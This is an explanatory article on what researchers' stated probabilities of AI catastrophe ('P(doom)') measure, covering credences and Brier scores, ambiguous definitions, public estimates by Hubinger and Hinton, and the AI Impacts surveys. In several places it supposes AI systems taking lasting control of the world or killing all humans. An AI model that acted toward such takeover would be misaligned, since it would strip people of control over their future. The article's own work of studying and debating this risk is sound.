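# What researchers' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe measure

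## What the numbers are meant to express

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the end of humanity or the permanent loss of its potential or its control over the future. AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have given figures ranging from close to zero to close to certainty. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but people also often have different events and periods in mind and make different assumptions. Nobody can check their answers afterwards the way one can check a weather forecast.

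The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment on the discussion site LessWrong in May 2009, in which the programmer Tim Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated it. Tyler was referring to predictions of the end of the world in general, such as the Doomsday Clock, rather than to AI in particular. For years the expression remained shorthand among LessWrong's readers and AI safety researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, began to warn the public about AI. Journalists and podcast hosts then started asking scientists and executives for their p(doom).

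### Credences and how to check them

Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer that gives a young driver a 3% chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among young drivers in earlier years. Nobody can calculate a P(doom) this way, because humanity has never gone extinct, as the volunteer-run reference site AISafety.info notes in *What is "p(doom)"?* The count can include other species or past causes of mass death, but the result then depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

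The number expresses a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. AISafety.info compares it to a bet on a match between two teams that have never met. Someone who gives team A a 20% chance has no past results to count, but might still bet against A at odds of 4 to 1, risking four dollars to win one. With a credence of 20%, they would expect to break even, so the odds they consider fair reveal their credence.

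People who know the objective chance of an event should match their credence to it. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes the philosopher David Lewis's version of this principle, which says that a rational person who knows that an event has a 50% chance will believe to degree 50% that it will happen, almost whatever else that person knows. The exception is reliable news from the future. Nobody knows the objective chance of AI catastrophe, and two well-informed people can hold very different credences about it without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

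A person who puts catastrophe at 20% is taking a position on AI and on what people will do with it, not describing their own mind. The philosophy article *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived. Amy is unsure about the package, so if her credence were a belief about her own mental state, it would have the wrong subject.

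The probability a person states may still differ from their credence. AISafety.info notes that people's figures can drift with whatever they are thinking about, even without new information. Isaac King (2024) argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that a high figure has come to signal membership among people who worry about AI, which gives speakers a reason to choose a number for how it will sound. The numbers are also imprecise. One commenter on King's post called them rough guesses, good to within a factor of ten at best. Another correctly replied that the factor should apply to the odds, so a guess of 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%.

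Still, words convey an estimate less clearly than numbers do. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her P(doom), she answered that she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. AISafety.info cites the exchange as a reason to use numbers, because another self-described optimist might mean less than 1%, and without figures the two would appear to agree.

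For ordinary forecasts, one good way to tell whether someone's credences deserve attention is to check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts, and good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

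A scoring rule captures more. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the forecaster who says "30%" every day scores 0.21. Another forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, who says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest scores 0.09.

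The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone's credence is q and they report p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the stated probability, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. A person who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

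This arrangement fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to compute the score. Forecasts can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, and then the penalty is p², which is smallest at p = 0. A forecaster who cares about the score should therefore answer "zero" whatever they believe, so the rule rewards false reassurance instead of honesty. Betting fails for a similar reason, since anyone who bets on extinction and wins cannot collect.

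Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who said 1% would have a better Brier score than someone who said 20%, but survival would be unsurprising under either estimate. Measuring calibration would require many separate cases, and there is only one human species. Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to score in principle, because someone could keep the records, but most of the deadlines are decades away. Researchers can score the same people on short-range questions about AI, which provides useful evidence, but skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to a one-off event that nobody has seen.

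### What a bare number leaves open

Definitions of P(doom) differ first in the event they describe. AISafety.info defines it as the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, in The Spectator, describes it as the strength of a person's belief that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will kill all humans in the coming decades. A careful person could give very different probabilities for these two events.

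Three terms need keeping apart:

- Extinction is the end of humanity, with no survivors.
- Existential catastrophe is wider. It covers extinction and also any permanent loss of humanity's potential or control. A much-quoted definition, which a reader reproduced under King's post, includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.
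- Global catastrophe, as forecasting studies use the phrase, is the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, but some existential catastrophes, including some extinctions, would not be global catastrophes. AI systems could take lasting control of the world without killing anyone, or humanity could dwindle to extinction over centuries. A global catastrophe may not be existential either, since a disaster could kill a fifth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild.

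One of King's readers invented a conversation that shows how much trouble the wider and narrower meanings can cause. Alice gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control to AI. Bob gives 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, and adds that building it is worth the risk. Bob actually puts loss of control at 95%, slightly higher than Alice does, but accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Alice comes away thinking that Bob expects things to go well, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be acceptable.

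People also differ on which causes count. Some include only disasters caused by AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Others include deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to help design a weapon. King has also met people who use the term for nuclear war and climate change. Under all of these definitions, it is unclear whether to count a war that AI hastened but that would have happened anyway.

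The probabilities may also cover different periods. King's list of possible meanings includes death within 5 to 10 years and death within 80 to 200 years, and King thinks the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. Lengthening the period can raise the probability but cannot lower it. For illustration, a constant risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 18% over two centuries, and would approach certainty over an unlimited future.

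Estimates also differ in their conditions, which matter as much as their deadlines and are easier to overlook. An unconditional probability is the chance of an event all things considered, while a conditional probability is its chance if something else happens. King's list includes two conditional probabilities, the chance that humans die soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do) and the same chance given superintelligence. Someone who thinks both are probably a long way off can consistently give high probabilities for these and a low one for AI killing everyone by 2100.

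Estimates also depend on how people are expected to respond to the danger. According to AISafety.info, the physicist Michael Nielsen criticizes people in the AI industry for treating P(doom) fatalistically, as though their own choices did not affect it. An unconditional figure should include the chance that governments and companies act in time. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be lethal without strict controls, but trusts that the obvious danger will lead to them, may therefore report a low number. A listener who doesn't know that reasoning could take the number to mean that controls are unnecessary.

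The last gap is between a person's independent impression and their all-things-considered belief. An independent impression is what they would conclude from their own reasoning alone, which can include other people's arguments but not the mere fact that others hold a view. An all-things-considered belief also gives weight to disagreement from other people, some of them better informed.

The EA Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to the blog Overcoming Bias. Rolf Nelson complained in a comment there that no accepted term existed for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others", and in the discussion that followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested "independent impression". The distinction is not always clear. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether a belief counts as a person's own impression or as one taken from others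 when one person has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers looking it up long ago.

The distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs matters most when someone collects several people's numbers. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) gives an example in which Adam's own view of a claim is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 0.4 independently. The average is about 0.53. If Beatrice hears Adam's view first and reports 0.6, halfway between their figures, the average rises to 0.6 because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. Lewis concludes that independent impressions are usually more helpful to report in public, even though people should act on their all-things-considered beliefs.

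Deferring to others can improve individual estimates but slow the group's progress toward the right answer. A reader of Lewis's essay described unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the crowd's average so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when the crowd's average counted for about 78% of each one, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests why a community of sensible people who all listen to one another may produce figures that agree more than their separate evidence warrants.

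### One set of beliefs, four numbers

In the discussion of King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader proposed replacing P(doom) with two numbers: the probability of AGI, and the probability of doom given AGI. The rule that joins such numbers is the law of total probability. Write C for catastrophe and A for the arrival of advanced AI. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

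where the vertical bar means "given". The overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, with each weighted by how likely its condition is. It therefore always lies between the highest and the lowest of them. The same rule works for any list of possibilities, as long as exactly one of them must come true.

Take someone who thinks advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century. If it does, this person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe before the century ends at 30% if governments do nothing new and 10% if they act. This person thinks governments are equally likely to act or not, and sees no chance of such a catastrophe from AI unless advanced AI arrives. If a catastrophe does happen, they think there is a 25% chance that it is human extinction and a 75% chance that it leaves humans alive but without control of their future.

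The first step is to average over what governments do, which gives the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI has arrived:

P(C | A) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

Next comes the chance that it arrives at all:

P(C) = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.12

A quarter of 12% is 3%. So this person, without changing their mind about anything, has four honest answers.

| Question about this century | Answer |
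|---|---|
| How likely is an existential catastrophe if advanced AI arrives and governments do nothing new? | 30% |
| How likely is one if advanced AI arrives? | 20% |
| How likely is one, all things considered? | 12% |
| How likely is human extinction from AI? | 3% |

The highest answer is ten times the lowest. If four people each gave one of these figures in an interview, a newspaper could cite them as evidence that experts are deeply divided, even if all four held the same beliefs.

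People with different views can also give the same P(doom). Suppose a second person gives advanced AI a 96% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 12.5% chance if it does. A third gives 15% and 80%. Both pairs multiply to 12%, the same as for the person in the table, so all three would seem to agree if asked only for a P(doom). If advanced AI then arrived, and they had learned nothing else, their figures would move to 20% for the person in the table, 12.5% for the second and 80% for the third.

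The rule can also be used to check a person's answers against each other when nobody can check them against events. Someone who gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, or whose overall probability lies outside the range of their conditional ones, has made an error that is detectable now. Passing this check proves little, since all three people above pass it and at most one of them can be right about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

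Evidence about what people's stated probabilities measure comes from their public remarks, large surveys of AI researchers, and experiments that vary a question's wording or answer format. Forecasters have contributed further evidence through a tournament, panels that estimate risk under different speeds of AI progress, and arguments in which a total is calculated from the probability of each step.

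## Estimates that researchers give in public

Like case reports in medicine, public remarks about P(doom) can show that something happens, but not how often. Interviews and posts can show what one person meant by a number and how other people then used it. They cannot show what researchers in general think, because journalists choose whom to ask and many of the people they ask decline to answer.

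### The Hubinger episode

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his thread, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

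Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low. He worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself, but did not explain how this would lead to human deaths.

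This estimate is more precisely specified than most that researchers give in public. The event is the death of all humans, and the deadline is September 2036. Hubinger used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and gave the number as his own. The estimate is consistent with calling current models low-risk, since it covers ten years of models that nobody has built yet. It mainly lacks an upper limit, because ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

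Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Some news outlets changed the estimate when they reported it. McGreevy (2026), in Fox Business's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the figure, the event and the deadline. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* for the San Francisco site SFist, kept the ten years but dropped "more than". The SFist article's summary also adds "without proper safeguards", which makes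 the unconditional estimate conditional.

Some outlets instead made errors about the speaker. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on Business Insider's coverage, credited the figure to Coxon. In South Africa, Briefly's *Shut It Down* quoted Hubinger correctly but called him a former Anthropic employee. He still worked there, which matters to readers judging whether the company stood to gain from the remark.

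The largest change came from a critic, Shendruk (2026), who quoted Hubinger accurately in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but a few lines later described the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade probably caused the slip. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years. Hubinger presumably expects most of the danger to come later, when models are more capable, which would make the difference between the two claims even larger. Shendruk's argument that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured anything, does not depend on the date.

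### Lists of P(doom) values

Journalists and campaigners often collect such figures in lists. Shendruk's list has five entries, from "above 0%" for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It defines P(doom) as human extinction and gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Axios reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

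Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is at the other end. He says that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Turning that comparison into a number would first require knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a more informative list called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It quotes the speakers, and sometimes the interviewer's question, so a reader can see what each person was estimating.

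| Speaker and year | Figure | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction or worse, within a year of something like human-level AI |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of such AI |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | 20% | Krakovna personally dies from AI before 2100 |
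| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", with no deadline |
| Emad Mostaque, 2024 | 50% | AI wipes out humanity, with no deadline |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | Above 80% | "p(doom)", with no event or deadline given |

Three people said 20%, each about something different. Krakovna's answer would cover an accident that killed her but left most of humanity alive. Christiano gave two answers together, for two different events, and one was more than twice the other. Hendrycks added that his figure had been about 20% two years earlier, so even a correctly recorded estimate may soon be out of date.

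The list is also selective. Everyone on it signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and LeCun does not appear. The list is good evidence that some eminent researchers are alarmed, but it cannot show how common their view is.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has given figures more often than most scientists, usually while warning people not to trust them. In an early interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he was asked to put a number on the danger. He laughed, said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and settled for "not inconceivable". According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his later statements, he first gave a figure of about 10% for catastrophic consequences to humanity in 2023, and raised it a year later.

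Since then he has mostly said 10–20%, but for different events. TechSpot quotes him giving 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a session in July 2025, reports his estimate as 20% for catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton gives a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. If Hinton thinks people might survive a takeover, his figure for extinction should be lower than his figure for takeover. Either he regards the two as nearly the same thing, or he uses one number for the general danger, whichever outcome is being discussed.

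Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe is "just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. The following month he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the same interview, according to 凤凰网, he called an estimate of only 1% silly. He was uncertain because humanity has never faced a technology that may soon be smarter than people. That is as much a reason to distrust confidence in disaster as confidence in safety, and it does not favour 10% over 3% or 40%.

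Hinton also said on *Newsnight* that the danger was getting closer. He had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. His probability has not risen to match, but this is not inconsistent, since a danger can arrive sooner without becoming more likely to arrive at all. The figure "10–20%" alone doesn't show how much sooner he now expects the danger.

In June 2024, Hinton took questions in a recorded session with METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". His estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was 10–20%.

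The first number is Hinton's independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered belief, so he can honestly hold both. A simple weighted average shows how much deference the difference implies. Suppose his own view is 50% and everyone he listens to says 1%. He would reach 10% by giving his own view a weight of about 18%, and 20% by giving it about 39%. If his colleagues are more worried than that, he must be giving their views even more weight. Anyone who averages his all-things-considered figure with those colleagues' figures counts their opinions twice.

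"I don't say that" could mean that Hinton changed his mind after listening to others, or that he still believes the higher figure but keeps it to himself. He called the lower estimate the plausible one, which favours the first reading but doesn't rule out the second. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent", while news reports generally give only the 10–20%. Both quotations are accurate, but readers who saw just one would have a poor idea of what Hinton thinks.

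### Reasons to shade an answer

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific. According to 凤凰网, he explained that he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious. By his own account, the figure is partly a signal. It may still be close to what he believes, but he did not give it because of a calculation.

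Other speakers may have purposes they state less openly. Isaac King argued that a high figure can mark someone as a member of the community that worries about AI. A figure near zero can also signal membership, among people who consider that community hysterical. Speakers also have a reason to avoid extreme figures, since a number far from the listener's own may lead the listener to dismiss the speaker. Someone who privately thinks 90% may therefore say 40%, and someone who thinks 0.1% may say 5% to worried colleagues. A very wide range avoids this problem. When an interviewer guessed at "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give the same range, which commits him to little beyond taking the risk seriously.

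Companies also have interests that could lead them to overstate or understate the risk. A warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful, which is why some people call such warnings fear marketing. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing and the companies profiting from them. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose money from a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

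A motive alone does not show that anyone has adjusted an estimate to suit it, because the same motive can explain both reassuring and alarming statements. Hubinger's post announced that the company has no plan for controlling its most dangerous future product, which seems an odd way to advertise a company before its listing. A cynic can answer that such frankness helps the reputation of a company that sells itself on safety.

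Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable, while he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the estimates that people inside the companies give in public tend to be too low, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. But this is the recollection of one person who had just resigned in protest, and nobody outside those conversations can check it.

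A proper test would ask similar people the same question and randomly assign them to sign their answers or stay anonymous. If the signed answers were systematically higher or lower, the gap would measure how much having an audience changes people's answers. Researchers could also use a list experiment, a method designed for embarrassing opinions. Half the participants see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the fifth, though no individual has revealed whether they do.

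Nobody appears to have published either experiment on AI risk. Anonymous surveys exist, including surveys of AI safety staff, but their respondents are not the people who talk to reporters, so survey answers and public statements could differ because different people gave them. Comparing researchers' answers before and after they leave a company would also help. A resignation is weak evidence of the probability a researcher holds, because a conscientious person might resign over a 5% risk as readily as over an 80% one. Hinton's remark to METR is one of the few cases in which someone has given both a public figure and a personal one and explained the difference.

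### Whether to ask for a number at all

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the practice of giving these estimates. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single probability "defeatist" and say they would prefer several, one for each way society might respond. Like Michael Nielsen, they worry about fatalism. Most people who give high figures may think the world could prevent a catastrophe but won't. If listeners take them to mean that it can't, everyone could stop trying to prevent one.

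They also object to how casually people in Silicon Valley trade P(doom) numbers, "a bit like baseball cards", as though a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth were not grounds for shutting down the field. Yudkowsky has suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that a person thinks would prevent extinction. That is a better way to find out how someone thinks the world works, but the answer still involves probability, because no policy brings the risk to zero and the person has to decide how low a risk counts as prevention.

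In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) observes that people often make forecasts as small talk, to get attention, or to build a reputation. He retells a story about an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who correctly predicted a lady's death. The king, alarmed, planned to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king, which was worthless as a forecast.

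Harford doubts that accuracy is enough to make a forecast useful for decisions. He describes a mainframe maker whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been exactly right and still useless to them, because it did not show that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, even if people knew that the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 12%, they would not know whether to prepare for engineered viruses, cyberattacks or a slow loss of control, which call for different defences.

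Defenders of P(doom) mostly concede that it is vague but reply that ordinary speech is no better. "I'm worried about AI" doesn't specify an event or a deadline any more than "50%" does, and "50%" at least shows that the speaker doesn't consider the danger remote. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* asks guests for their P(doom) and says that more than a third give figures below 10% or above 90%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball easier to follow once Tegmark had given a figure above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%. Much of their disagreement about policy seemed to him to follow from that gap.

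This is a fair defence of the number as an opening question, but a less convincing defence of the number on its own. People can tell that "worried" is vague, but "50%" sounds precise, so they may not think to ask what it means. Different definitions could easily explain a difference between 10% and 20%, but probably not one as large as Tegmark and Ball's. Even then, it is worth checking that both people mean the same event.

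### From a number to a decision

Hinton's favourite argument works with only a rough probability. He told the Guardian that if someone said a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on. You would stay off at 5% or 20% too, so the dispute over whether 10–20% is scientific matters less than it first appears. But the argument works only if the risk is more than negligible, and stating a number does not show that it is. It also assumes that you lose little by staying off the bus. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will think that staying off means losing lives AI could have saved, and will want to weigh those lives against the risk of a crash.

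The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes that kind of comparison possible by counting lives. In Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. If their work reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation multiplies the change in probability by the number of people alive:

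0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

Here 0.1% is a reduction in percentage points, which would take a risk of 10% down to 9.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected saving would be 800,000 lives. On Gowers's figures, there is one chance in a thousand that the work prevents human extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody from it, so an expected saving is not a forecast of how many people the institute will save.

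The 0.1% is the weak point, because nobody could observe the difference between a 10% risk and a 9.9% risk. The estimate of what the institute can achieve therefore has even less evidence behind it than an ordinary P(doom). Very small guesses still produce large totals. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and enthusiasts could claim those odds for almost anything. By the same arithmetic, a well-meant project that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cause eight million deaths in expectation.

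P(doom) has little effect on this calculation. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 50% would calculate the same benefit from the same percentage-point reduction. The total risk only limits how large the reduction can be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.05% must reject Gowers's example, because even eliminating the risk would save four million expected lives, half of what he hopes to save with a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

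## The large surveys of published AI researchers

Surveys avoid the main weakness of press interviews because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know what anyone thinks. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. They are the source of the often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

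AI Impacts held its latest round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. She also promises them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her long defence of the method. The most recent figures available are therefore from October 2023, three years ago.

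### Invitations and replies

The three published rounds, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, used very similar questions. In each round, the organisers defined an expert as anyone who had published at certain leading AI venues the year before. This rule is easy to check, and it gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as a famous professor.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, and its peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) added more about the 2022 round. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML are the main machine learning conferences.

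| Round | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 | 15% |

For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team offered everyone $50, or an equal donation to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

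Each participant received only some of the questions, chosen at random, so far fewer than 2,778 people answered most of them. But 2,704 people (97%) answered a question that gave extinction as an example of a bad outcome, and 2,637 (95%) answered one of three questions about extinction itself. Some readers have mistakenly taken the small numbers for individual questions as a sign that hardly anyone was willing to discuss extinction.

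### The questions and the results

In the question that almost everyone answered, participants assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The three extinction questions do not include that assumption, and each participant saw only one of them:

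- The basic wording asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The loss-of-control wording asks about the same outcome but names its cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year wording is the basic one with "within the next 100 years" added.

Participants could type any number from 0 to 100. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

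| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Each of these events includes human extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, so the extinction questions are closer to questions about existential catastrophe. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. It thinks the share may be low, because several participants mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

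### Why the mean is three times the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and extreme answers have no special influence on it. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, so a few high answers can raise it a lot. Suppose eleven people give these probabilities:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The 11 answers add up to 178, so the mean is 16.2%. The basic wording gave the same median and mean. The two most worried people account for two-thirds of the total. If both had said 25% instead, the mean would have been 9.8% and the median would still have been 5%.

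The real answers were similarly spread out. For the basic wording, Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 19 points, the distance between the answers one-quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list. The lower answer must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one must lie between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of participants therefore gave 19% or more, while at least half gave 5% or less. Neither 5% nor 16% is a view that most of them share, though this doesn't settle which is the better way to combine their estimates.

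A median can also stay the same while opinions change. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, the median for an "extremely bad" effect was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Many people probably answered exactly 5% because it is a round number, so the median can stay there even when answers above and below it shift. But Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by another team, of authors at the same two conferences, in which the median was 2%.

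The extinction questions showed no such fall. The mean answer to the basic wording was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, so whether researchers became less worried that year depends on the question.

The exact size of a very low answer hardly affects either average. Someone who types "0" may mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. AI Impacts says that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, and correctly adds that this would not change the median. It would still matter for measuring how far apart researchers are, because one in a thousand is a million times as likely as one in a billion.

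### A narrower event with a higher probability

Human extinction because people cannot control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so the event in the loss-of-control wording cannot be more likely than the event in the basic wording. Yet the loss-of-control wording produced higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. The same happened in 2022, when the medians were also 10% and 5% and the means were 20.5% and 15.7%.

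No participant saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If every participant would have given loss of control a probability no higher than that of the basic event, the median and mean for loss of control should not have been higher either, except by chance.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for 2023. The means differ by 3.2 points, and the published standard deviations of 23 and 26 points imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for that difference:

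√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2

Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. At least some participants must have been willing to give the narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader outcome that includes it.

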